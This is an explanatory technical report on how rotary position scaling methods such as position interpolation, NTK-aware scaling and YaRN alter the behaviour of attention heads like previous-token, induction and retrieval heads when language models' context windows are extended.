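# How context-window extension changes the functions of existing attention heads

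## Attention heads, their roles and rotary position encoding

The context window of a language model is the amount of text it can use at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers usually train a model on short sequences first, often of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. They lengthen the window afterwards by changing how the model encodes each token's position, then continuing training on long documents. The extended model starts from the original model's weights, so it begins with the same attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model uses and what information it copies from them.

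Researchers have assigned roles to many attention heads, such as attending to the previous token or copying from an earlier passage. Many of the experiments that identified these roles used inputs of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Context extension changes the values a head uses to compute attention, and the training that follows can change the head's weights, so a role identified on short inputs may no longer describe what the head does.

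### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has several attention heads; Mistral-7B, a small open model that recurs in this literature, has 1,024 in total. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The current token's query and the keys of the tokens so far determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values are what it copies from them.

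For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the number of dimensions in the head, often 128. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, l)), summed over all positions l up to i

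Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head sums the tokens' value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current token's vector. The weights always sum to one, so a head has no direct way to give every token zero weight.

### The roles researchers assign

Assigning a role to an attention head means claiming that it performs one describable function. The evidence comes from where the head attends, how its output affects the prediction, and what the model can no longer do without it. Positional heads attend by relative position regardless of the tokens' content, while content heads attend by matching the meaning or identity of tokens.

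The simplest positional role is that of the previous-token head. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a study of heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models, defines this as a head that attends mainly from position i to position i − 1. In "the cat sat", such a head attends from "sat" to "cat".

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the circuit in small models as two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies "cat" into the vector at "sat". The induction head's query at the second "cat" then matches that copy, so the head attends to "sat". Because the induction head matches content using information from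 a positional head, a change that disturbs the previous-token head could break induction without changing the induction head's own weights.

For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where repetition is the only usable clue. At each repeated token, the head must attend to the token that followed it the first time, and its output must raise that token's probability. *HeadMem* (2026), a paper on reusing heads as a compact memory, gives a typical measurement. It repeats a sequence of 200 random tokens once, making an input of about 400 tokens. It then takes the head's mean attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, averaged over eight sequences. The same test also identifies duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first occurrence itself.

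An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that absorbs attention when a head has nothing relevant to attend to. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe if one comes just before the current token, and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels and found about 60 percent of raw attention on sinks, defined broadly as the first 64 positions, newlines and any token holding more than 5 percent of the attention. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over its last 64 tokens hurt the model more than deleting the head, which fits the idea that attention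 on a sink adds almost nothing to the output.

Attention patterns alone do not show that a head matters. To test that, researchers remove (ablate) the head, typically by setting its output to zero, and look for what the model can no longer do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the heads that copy single tokens and found that models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Other heads, which copy whole words by meaning, still worked, so the ablation showed which kind of copying the removed heads were needed for.

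Activation patching replaces one component's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Suppose the model runs on two texts, one in which the cat sat on the mat and one in which it slept there. If inserting a head's output from the second run into the first changes the prediction from "sat" to "slept", that output carried the word. Outputs can also be swapped between a model and its extended version, because both have the same heads in the same places.

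Most attention heads perform several operations, so a role name usually describes only one of them. Oskin sorted the attention that did not fall on sinks into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or reading content 65 or more tokens back. The median head gave only 23 percent of this attention to its largest operation, and 1,005 of the 1,024 heads counted as diffuse. This result depends partly on how broad the categories are. When the twelve operations were merged into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local. Context extension could change how a head divides its attention among operations even if the head keeps performing the one it is named for.

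### The needle test and the retrieval score

The heads most closely tied to long context are retrieval heads, which copy requested information from anywhere in the input. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified these heads with the needle test, in which a model must repeat one fact (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. Their needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in San Francisco, on a sunny day. The model must be unable to supply the fact from memory, so that a right answer has to come from the text.

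While the model writes its answer, the researchers check every head at every token. A head gets credit for a token if the input token with its largest attention weight lies inside the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing. The retrieval score of head h is

score(h) = (needle tokens that h copied) / (all tokens in the needle)

Suppose the needle reads "eat one sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with each of its ten words a single token. A head scores 0.9 if its strongest attention falls on the right word every time except for "a", when it falls on a sink. A head that attends most strongly to the right word only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten depths. They classified a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded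 0.1.

Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed that threshold in the models tested, and between 45 and 73 percent never copied anything. Masking the 50 or so highest-scoring heads brought every model's needle score below 50, and the models wrote fluent but false sentences. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. This is strong causal evidence for the group, but an individual head's score is harder to interpret because it is an average. A head that scores 0.1 may copy one word in every test or the whole needle in a tenth of them. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only for some content. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that studies of fixed circuits therefore do not fully explain how a model shifts its attention from one generated token to the next.

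The score also overlaps with induction. When the model has written "Dolores" and is about to write "Park", a head scores by attending from "Dolores" to "Park" in the needle, as an induction head would. *HeadMem* found that the retrieval heads it detected in Llama and Mistral models collectively showed this pattern. In Qwen2.5, the detected heads attended to the matching word itself, which is "Dolores" in this example. The label "retrieval head" can therefore cover different mechanisms in different model families.

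### Rotary position encoding

In plain attention, the score formula does not depend on token positions. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, points out that shuffling the input therefore only shuffles the output in the same way. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds information about order by rotating the queries and keys before the head compares them, and leaves the values unchanged.

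RoPE splits the d dimensions of a head into d/2 rotary pairs and treats the two numbers in each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position m it turns the arrow by the angle mθ:

(x, y) → (x cos mθ − y sin mθ, x sin mθ + y cos mθ)

Let the query at position m have an arrow of length |q| that pointed at angle α before the rotation, and the key at position n an arrow of length |k| at angle β. After the rotation they point at α + mθ and β + nθ. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the pair contributes

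|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)θ)

The contribution depends on the positions only through their difference, m − n. If both tokens move 1,000 places down the text, it stays the same. The head's score is the sum of these contributions over all pairs, divided by √d as before.

Each pair turns at its own speed. For pair r, counted from 0,

θᵣ = b^(−2r/d), and the wavelength is 2π · b^(2r/d) tokens

The wavelength is the number of tokens the pair needs for a full turn. The constant b, the base, sets how slow the slowest pairs are; early models mostly used 10,000, and later ones often use 500,000 or more. A head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000 has these wavelengths:

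| Rotary pair | Wavelength in tokens | Turns in a 4,096-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 |

In a 4,096-token window, pairs 0 to 45 complete a full turn and pairs 46 to 63 do not. Li gives the same boundary for Llama 2, where 92 of the 128 dimensions complete a turn. The slowest pair turns only about 27 degrees across the window. Training therefore covers every angle of the fast pairs many times, but only a small range of angles for the slowest ones. On longer texts, slow pairs turn to angles that never occurred in training unless they are rescaled.

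The fast pairs suit positional heads, because a turn of one radian (57 degrees) per token separates neighbours sharply, while the slow pairs suit content heads, because a match between two words changes little when they move a few hundred tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues found roughly this division in Gemma 7B. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its highest score at exactly that distance, and they dispute the common belief that RoPE makes attention fade with distance.

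### How models reach long windows

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so most developers leave it until late. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues describe the usual procedure as modifying the position encoding and then continuing to pretrain at the new length. The modification rescales the rotation, for instance by dividing every position by a scaling factor s, by raising the base, or by treating fast and slow pairs differently, as YaRN does. The factor s is the extended window divided by the native window, which is the longest sequence the model was trained on before extension.

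*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers extended a family of fully open models from a window of 8,192 tokens to 65,536. After pretraining, they applied YaRN and trained for another 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) at the longer window. Long documents made up 34 percent of that data. In an early trial, this mix lowered scores on short tasks by 0.8 points, while a mix with 66 percent long documents lowered them by 2.5 points.

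Five technical reports from 2026 show how much the lengths vary: *Mellum2 Technical Report*, *Apertus 1.5*, *A.X K2 Technical Report*, *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

| Report | Native window | Extended window | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 8,192 | 65,536 | 8 |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 8,192 | 131,072 | 16 |
| *Apertus 1.5* | 8,192 | 262,144, in four steps | 32 |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 4,096 | 128K, in two steps | 32 |
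| *DeepSeek-V4* | 4K | 1M, by way of 16K and 64K | about 250 |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 64K | 1M | about 16 |

The last row shows that the "short" stage is no longer always short. The base also varies. A.X K2 used a base of 10,000 for the 4,096-token stage and 1 million for the 32K stage. YaRN then extended the window to 256K without changing the base again. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a base of 500,000 from the start, with pretraining at 8,192 tokens. With those settings, only 35 of the 64 pairs in a 128-dimension head complete a turn during pretraining.

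Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 have layers with sliding-window attention, which reads only a fixed stretch of recent tokens, and both models apply YaRN only to the layers that read the full context. A head in a sliding-window layer therefore keeps its old rotation angles and window length, and any change in it must come from training or from what earlier layers pass to it. *Olmo 3* lists extension phases ranging from under 20 billion to 840 billion training tokens, so a finding about heads after a short phase may not hold after a long one. DeepSeek-V4 also switched to sparse attention, in which each token reads only a selection of earlier ones, at the 64K stage, so comparing its heads before and after extension would not separate the effects of the two changes.

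This account does not apply to a few current models. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5 baseline that rotates only a quarter of its dimensions, with a base of 10 million, and moves from 8K to 64K without rescaling. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports removing RoPE during extension, since the model's other layers encode token order in another way. Kimi K3, which has a window of 1 million tokens, does not use RoPE at all, according to the architecture description from SGLang, a project for running language models.

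### Four senses of keeping a function

The claim that a head "keeps its function" through extension can mean at least four things:

- The attention pattern is the same. On the same text, the head reads the same tokens with about the same weights.
- The rank is the same. If one orders all heads by a measure such as the retrieval score, the head keeps its place.
- The causal effect is the same. Ablating the head harms the same behaviour by about the same amount.
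- The share of the work is the same. The head supplies the same fraction of what all heads together contribute to the task.

Context-window extension could weaken retrieval heads without changing their ranking. If it halved every head's retrieval score, the best head might fall from 0.9 to 0.45, but the old and new scores would still correlate perfectly. Wu and colleagues used such a correlation, above 0.8, to conclude that extended models retrieve with the same heads as their base models. The retrieval score itself can also miss a loss of strength, because it depends only on which token gets the largest weight. A head whose weight on the right word drops from 0.8 to 0.2 can keep a perfect score while copying a quarter as much.

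The share of a task that a group of heads performs can differ from the causal effect of removing them, because several heads can do the same job. Suppose ten heads carry out a task, and after long-context training ten other heads contribute equally to it. Removing the original ten may still ruin performance, although they now do only half the task. Or the other ten may compensate, so that the ablation shows little effect even though the original heads work exactly as before.

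The length of the test input matters in every case, because a head can behave identically in the old and new models on 400 random tokens and differently at 100,000. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 comparable models, extended them all with the same recipe, and found that scores on an 8K benchmark before extension explained only about a third of the variation in scores on the 32K version afterwards. They measured benchmark scores, not heads, but their result gives little reason to assume that short tests are enough. People who use a model's internals to inspect or monitor it need to know which of the four senses holds, because a detector fitted to short inputs can fail on long ones. Training a detector directly on long inputs cost 22 times as much in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

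## How rotary scaling changes a head's attention scores

A model that keeps its original rotation breaks down soon after the text exceeds its native window. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA 7B, which Meta had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. At that length its perplexity was 7.2, equivalent to choosing each next token from about seven equally likely options. At 4,096 tokens its perplexity was above 1,000. Developers therefore change the rotation before long-context training starts, which alters the scores of every head it applies to before any weights are updated.

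### Why unscaled rotation fails

The calculations in this section use one example head with 128 dimensions, a base of 10,000 and a native window of 4,096 tokens, extended by a factor of s = 8 to 32,768.

The slowest of the head's 64 rotary pairs turns 0.000115 radians per token. It never turned more than 0.47 radians in training, but it turns 3.7 radians at a distance of 32,000 tokens. Suppose the query and key vectors in this pair point the same way before rotation when their content matches. The pair then adds |q| |k| times the cosine of the rotation angle to the attention score. The cosine stays between 1 and 0.89 within the native window but falls to −0.85 at 32,000 tokens, so a match that raised the score at every training distance lowers it at this one.

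The errors can also be much larger than a change of sign. Chen and colleagues point out that a head's score is a sum of sines and cosines of the distance. With 64 pairs, such a sum can take almost any shape. Training keeps it moderate at the distances it covers but doesn't constrain it elsewhere. When they fitted such sums to random points between −1 and 1 over 2,048 tokens, the fitted curve exceeded 8,000 beyond that range. Trained heads are not random fits, so this result shows a risk but doesn't measure how a real head behaves.

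*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines real heads, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Within the native window, a head's queries and keys form two tight clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most scores are negative. The attention sink has a very short key vector, so its score is near zero, which is usually the highest score available. Beyond the training length of 8,192 tokens, the extra rotation scatters the two clusters until they overlap. Some distant keys then get positive scores, and the sink's share of attention falls towards zero. With the rotation left out of the calculation, the sink's share stayed roughly constant at all lengths.

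This helps explain a failure that Chen and colleagues describe. A model with a 2,048-token window cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even if the answer is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens back. Distances of 100 tokens were common in training, but softmax divides attention among all the tokens, and those more than 2,048 positions back can take attention away from the answer.

Training on long text without changing the rotation extends the usable context window only slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps, Chen and colleagues had extended LLaMA's window from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

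Another approach is to remove the slow pairs so that no unseen angles remain. Wertheimer and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in which every pair completed a turn within the 4,096-token window. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and counting tasks, it scored 16 at 4,096 tokens, while the same model with ordinary RoPE scored 40. At 8,192 tokens it still scored 8, while the ordinary model fell to 0.01. So unseen angles account for the sudden collapse, but heads also need the slow pairs to match content.

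### Position interpolation

All the methods below multiply the frequency of each rotary pair by some factor. If gᵣ is the multiplier for pair r, the pair's contribution becomes

|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n) gᵣ θᵣ)

At a distance of Δ tokens, the pair now contributes exactly what it used to contribute at gᵣΔ tokens. This report calls gᵣΔ the pair's effective distance. The methods differ only in how they choose gᵣ, apart from one extra adjustment in YaRN.

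Position interpolation (PI), which Chen and colleagues introduced, divides every position by s, so

gᵣ = 1/s for every pair

In the example, scaling gives distance 32,000 an effective distance of 4,000. The slowest pair then turns 0.46 radians instead of 3.7, which is inside its trained range. But scaling also shrinks shorter distances, so distance 4,000, which the model already handled, now has an effective distance of 500.

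PI does more harm to the fast pairs. The fastest pair turned 1 radian per token before scaling and now turns 0.125. If its contribution peaks at distance 0, moving one token away used to cut it to 54 percent of the maximum. Under PI it stays at 99 percent, so this pair hardly distinguishes adjacent tokens. If its contribution peaked at distance 1, it now peaks at distance 8.

PI makes heads compute scores at fractional distances, such as 12.125 tokens, which never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues prove that between two whole-number distances, the score differs from a straight line between the scores at those distances by at most d/295 times the largest |q| |k| of any pair of dimensions, or 0.43 times that product when d is 128. This bound is about 600 times smaller than their bound for unscaled positions. It guarantees that the scores stay moderate, but not that the highest score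 still falls on the right token. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) found in *YaRN* that the bound predicts the behaviour of models poorly.

With PI at s = 4, LLaMA 7B was usable at 8,192 tokens even before fine-tuning, with a perplexity below 20. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, its perplexity at that length fell to 6.95, slightly better than the original model's at 2,048 tokens.

### NTK-aware scaling and larger bases

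Unseen angles occur only in slow pairs, so there is little reason to compress the fast ones. NTK-aware scaling, which the developer bloc97 posted on Reddit in 2023, compresses each pair more the slower it is. The name refers to neural tangent kernel theory, according to which networks struggle to learn fine detail from inputs that lack high frequencies. Peng and colleagues wrote the method up formally. It replaces the base b by

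b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

which is equivalent to the multipliers

gᵣ = s^(−2r/(d−2))

The exponent is chosen so that the fastest pair does not change and the slowest slows down by a factor of exactly s. In the example, the new base is about 82,700. The fastest pair still turns 1 radian per token, and the slowest turns 0.46 radians at distance 32,000, as under PI.

NTK-aware scaling takes all the slow pairs except the slowest past the angles they reached in training, to different degrees. Pair 50, for example, never completed a turn in training, where its largest angle was 3.07 radians. NTK-aware scaling slows it by a factor of only 5.2, so it reaches 4.72 radians at the end of the extended window. Peng and colleagues say this is why NTK-aware scaling does better than PI without fine-tuning but worse after it, and why users have to set s higher than the extension they want. For pair 46 to stay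 within its trained angles up to 32,768 tokens, s would have to be about 17.

A plain increase of the base skips the formula. Developers pick a large new base b′, and the multipliers follow:

gᵣ = (b/b′)^(2r/d)

Meta's Code Llama used a base of 1 million in 2023. The required base depends on the native window as well as the target. A formula that Li reproduces from earlier work on Llama 2 gives about 192,000 for the example, more than twice the NTK-aware value. Li warns against treating this result as a hard limit for other models, and developers often use much larger bases. A base of 500,000 keeps every slow pair inside its trained angles, but it slows the slowest pair 47-fold, which reduces a distance of 32,000 to an effective distance of only 680 for that pair.

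There is a second argument for large bases, which has nothing to do with unseen angles. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, explain it with a result about similar and random keys. If the entries of queries and keys are random and independent, the average advantage of a similar key over a random one at distance Δ is proportional to

cos(Δθ₀) + cos(Δθ₁) + … + cos(Δθ₆₃)

This sum shrinks as the distance grows, and a larger base makes it shrink more slowly. The point where it reaches zero should mark the longest usable context. However, *MrRoPE* (Tian, Zhu et al., 2026) puts that point at about 1,000 tokens for Llama 2, which works at 4,096. The mismatch probably comes from the assumption of random entries, since trained heads don't use all pairs equally.

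### YaRN

YaRN sets the multiplier from the number of turns each pair completed in the native window. Let tᵣ be that number. Peng and colleagues define

gᵣ = (1 − γᵣ)/s + γᵣ

where γᵣ is 0 if tᵣ is below 1, 1 if tᵣ is above 32, and (tᵣ − 1)/31 in between. The limits of 1 and 32 are values that worked well for Llama models.

A pair that completed many turns can only encode relative position, since each of its angles recurs at many distances. The model needs such pairs to order nearby tokens, so YaRN leaves their frequencies unchanged. A pair that never completed a turn has a different angle for every distance in the window, and YaRN divides its frequency by s, as PI does. YaRN also sharpens attention with a temperature, which affects all pairs alike.

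In the example, YaRN keeps pairs 0 to 20 as they were, blends pairs 21 to 45, and slows pairs 46 to 63 by a factor of 8. The multipliers of the four methods compare as follows:

| Rotary pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | PI | NTK-aware | YaRN | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 46 | 0.87 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
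| 63 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.02 |

A multiplier above 0.125 creates unseen angles only in pairs that did not complete a turn. The only such multiplier in the last two rows is 0.22, for pair 46 under NTK-aware scaling.

The best evidence that angles matter more than text length comes from two of the YaRN models. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 65,536 tokens with s = 16 and fine-tuned it for 400 steps. They then switched to s = 32 and trained for 200 more steps, still on texts of 65,536 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the s = 16 model had a perplexity above 10, while the s = 32 model had a perplexity of 2.37. Neither had trained on texts of that length, but at s = 32 the slow pairs stay within the angles covered in the original pretraining.

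Leaving the fast pairs unscaled also protects abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B by s = 16 with each method and fine-tuned each version for 400 steps. On MMLU, a four-choice exam, the original model scored 35.7. PI scored 25.9, which is close to guessing, while YaRN scored 30.0 and YaRN's frequency blend without the temperature scored 32.7. Chen and colleagues had reported good perplexity for PI at the same scaling factor, though with more fine-tuning.

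### Which methods are in use

YaRN and larger bases are now the usual choices, often together. According to Li, Ren and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3 models use a larger base for long-context training and apply YaRN only at inference, to go beyond the training length. Recent papers mostly use NTK-aware scaling as a baseline. Google's Gemma 3 still uses PI, but only in the layers that attend to the full context, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report*.

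The Mellum 2 report compares three recipes: YaRN on the full-attention layers only, a larger rotary base on all layers, and no change. YaRN did best, and its lead grew with context length. The unchanged model collapsed past 32K even with training. The comparison doesn't show that YaRN's multipliers are better than those of a larger base, because the second recipe also changed the sliding-window layers, which didn't need changing.

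Some systems change the rotation as the text grows. Dynamic scaling, which the first Qwen 7B used with the NTK-aware formula, sets s to the current length divided by the native window, with a minimum of 1. A text that fits in the native window therefore gets the original rotation, and every head computes its original scores. On longer texts, a head's scores depend on distance differently at 10,000 tokens than at 30,000. Li notes that if a model rotates the keys of earlier tokens before storing them for reuse, those keys no longer match when the scale changes.

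### Which pairs need scaling

Two newer methods test whether YaRN divides the pairs correctly. Tian and colleagues treat the angles of the pairs as the digits of a number, with fast pairs as the low digits and slow pairs as the high ones. Extending the window then means enlarging the bases of some or all digits so that they can represent larger numbers. NTK-aware scaling enlarges every base equally. YaRN enlarges only the bases of the middle digits, with the largest increases for the faster pairs among them. MrRoPE-Pro, the better of their two methods, also enlarges only the middle bases, but with the largest increases for the slower pairs. In the running example, it would give pair 32 a multiplier of 0.63, compared with 0.28 under YaRN, and every pair outside the middle group the same multiplier as YaRN.

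On Llama 3 8B, extended from 8K to 128K without further training, MrRoPE-Pro scored 86.6 on RULER at 128K and YaRN scored 79.9. At 8K the two were almost equal, at 96.2 and 95.5. Every middle pair completed at least one turn in training, so the model did not need these pairs compressed to avoid unseen angles. The result suggests that YaRN slows the rotation of many of them more than it should, at least when no training follows. Tian and colleagues did not test whether MrRoPE-Pro's advantage lasts through long-context training.

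In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters from scratch with learned rotary frequencies, using one multiplier per dimension pair, shared across all heads and layers. The fast pairs nearly kept their initial frequencies, the middle pairs slowed down, and the slowest nearly stopped rotating. Models trained on longer sequences kept more of their pairs rotating. YaRN sets its frequencies by a rule and has the same broad pattern.

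The learned models also developed one pair that carried most of the positional signal, with a wavelength about 2.2 times the training length. Inside the window, this pair lowers the scores of other tokens according to their distance. Just past the window, its cosine changes sign and it raises them. When Karypis and colleagues applied PI to that pair alone, perplexity no longer exploded on long inputs, and the result was about as good as applying YaRN's frequency blend to all pairs. One badly placed pair can therefore cause most of the failure. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no such dominant pair, so applying PI to a single pair would probably not work for them.

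### A different function of distance

Scaling changes how a head's attention scores vary with distance, even though its weights stay the same. The size of the change depends on which rotary pairs the head uses. For example, if a head's score comes only from the slowest pair and a perfect match right next to the current token scores 10, an equally good match 4,000 tokens back scores 8.95 before extension. After softmax, the distant match gets only 35 percent of the near match's weight. With PI, NTK-aware scaling or YaRN at s = 8, the distant match scores 9.98 and gets 98 percent of the near match's weight, so the head loses almost all of its preference for recent matches.

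A head that used only the fastest pair would not change under YaRN, NTK-aware scaling or a larger base, but under PI it would lose most of its ability to pick out a neighbouring token. The effect on a head that relies on pair 32 depends heavily on the method, since the multipliers range from 0.125 to 0.63.

Most heads use several pairs at once. PI slows all the pairs equally, so a head's new score at any distance equals its old score at one-eighth of that distance. The other methods slow the pairs by different amounts, so this equivalence no longer holds. Under YaRN, a real distance of 800 tokens has an effective distance of 800 for the fastest pair, about 225 for pair 32 and 100 for the slowest. Each of the resulting angles occurred in training, but no single distance produced that combination.

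This mismatch seems to do less harm than blurring the fast pairs, judging by the models tested without further training. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model and tested it at twice its native window on three variants of the needle test. It scored zero on all three with PI, between 16 and 21 percent with NTK-aware scaling, and between 0.5 and 18 percent with YaRN.

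Gelberg and colleagues conclude that no rescaling can work without further training. They argue that a slow pair stays within its trained angles only if its multiplier is 1/s or less, and that this much compression necessarily shifts attention in the heads that match content. In their tests, a model with YaRN kept its perplexity low but could not retrieve anything from further back than the native window, as if its input had been cut to that length.

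Rotary scaling shifts the attention scores in all of these models, but some still perform well at twice their native window. In tests by Tian and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with YaRN scored 92.1 on RULER at 16K, twice its native window, without long-context training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained by Wertheimer and colleagues scored 0.01 at twice its window without YaRN and 36 with it, close to its original 40. Larger or better-trained models seem to work well despite the shift, perhaps because the right token often still has the highest score.

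Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, measure which pairs a head relies on. For a given query and key, they square |q| |k| for each pair and add up the squares. The high-frequency share is the square root of the fraction of that sum that comes from the fast pairs. When the share is high, moving a key by one token changes its score noticeably, but the head's preference between two different keys can reverse as their distance from the query changes. When the share is low, preferences are stable, but a key gets nearly the same score at adjacent positions. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys must have one problem or the other beyond some context length.

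Since heads differ in this share, one set of multipliers is unlikely to suit them all. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for scaling heads differently. It extended Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K by tuning the frequencies and scaling parameters on as few as 100 samples, with all model weights frozen, and got much better results on long-context tasks than YaRN. But when Karypis and colleagues trained from scratch, multipliers shared by all heads worked better than separate ones. The two findings are compatible if heads that learn together with their frequencies can adapt to a common set, while the heads of a finished model already rely on particular pairs.

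## Heads that attend by position

A head that attends to the previous token must distinguish position i − 1 from positions i and i − 2, and only the fast rotary pairs separate neighbouring positions sharply enough for this. Position interpolation (PI) slows those pairs, while YaRN leaves them unchanged, so the choice of scaling method should matter a great deal for positional heads.

### How rotation produces a previous-token pattern

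Barbero and colleagues show how to build such a head by hand. Give every token the same query and the same key, so that content plays no part. Then, in each rotary pair, turn the key ahead of the query by θ, the angle that the pair covers in one token. At a distance of Δ tokens the pair contributes

|q| |k| cos((Δ − 1)θ)

Every pair contributes most to the attention score at Δ = 1, no matter how fast it rotates. Increasing the norms of the queries and keys widens the gap between the score at Δ = 1 and the others, so the softmax weight on the previous token can get arbitrarily close to 1.

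The head needs several pairs because each pair's score repeats as distance grows. In the running example (128 dimensions and a base of 10,000), the fastest pair gives a token 45 places back 99.98 percent of the score it gives the previous token, since 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns. The third-fastest pair adds almost nothing at that distance, so the previous token still has the higher total score. Slow pairs also peak at Δ = 1, but they fall off so gradually that they add nearly the same amount for all nearby tokens.

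Without position encoding, a single head cannot produce this pattern. If the same token appears twice in a row at the start of a text, both copies have the same key and get the same score, so neither can receive more than half the weight.

Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer that roughly follows the construction. On a short text, Barbero and colleagues measured scores of 14 to 35 for the previous token and −1.5 to 5 for the current one. Perfect alignment would have given 55 to 102, so the head reaches only 18 to 45 percent of the possible score. Two heads that attend to the current token reach roughly 70 to 90 percent. This is easier because their queries and keys only need to match, whereas a previous-token head needs a different rotation between them in each pair of dimensions.

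Heads like these are unusual. Most of Gemma's heads rely on slow pairs, and the model uses fast pairs most in its first and last layers. Llama 3.1 8B, whose RoPE base is 500,000, also has a last-layer head that attends to the current token and uses mainly fast pairs.

### Other fixed offsets

The same mechanism can produce a peak at other distances. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, forming a diagonal line in a grid of attention weights. A head's slash score at offset Δ is the average weight it gives to the token Δ positions back. They measured this score on 500 long prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, and counted heads that scored at least 0.1. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all had such heads, with offsets of 0 to 4.

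The pattern hardly depends on the text, since slash scores on prompts of random tokens were mostly similar or higher. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the queries and keys being almost the same for every token before rotation. In each model, a single direction accounted for an average of more than 90 percent of the total squared size of either the queries or the keys of these heads. When the queries and keys don't vary from token to token, the score depends only on the distance between tokens and is a sum of cosines, one for each rotary pair.

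To see which pairs matter, they divided all 64 into fast, medium and slow groups and stopped the rotation of six pairs in one group at a time. Stopping fast pairs lowered the slash scores most, stopping medium pairs had a mild effect, and stopping slow pairs had the least effect.

Llama and Qwen also have much weaker patterns at offsets of hundreds or thousands of tokens. One Qwen head has a peak at an offset of 937, with an average weight of around 0.001. These patterns are probably more fragile under YaRN, because slowing a pair causes a phase error that grows with distance. In the running example at s = 8, the phase error for pair 25 is 0.01 radians at an offset of 1 and 10 radians, more than one and a half turns, at an offset of 937. A distant peak that depends on medium pairs would move or disappear. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, because they kept their prompts short enough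 to avoid context extension.

### Scoring a head as positional or content-driven

A high slash score shows where a head attends, but not whether it attends there because of the token's position or its content. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, separate the two cases by reordering the earlier tokens. A head acts positionally if the score at each position stays the same after the shuffle, and symbolically, as a content head, if each token keeps its score when it moves. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score.

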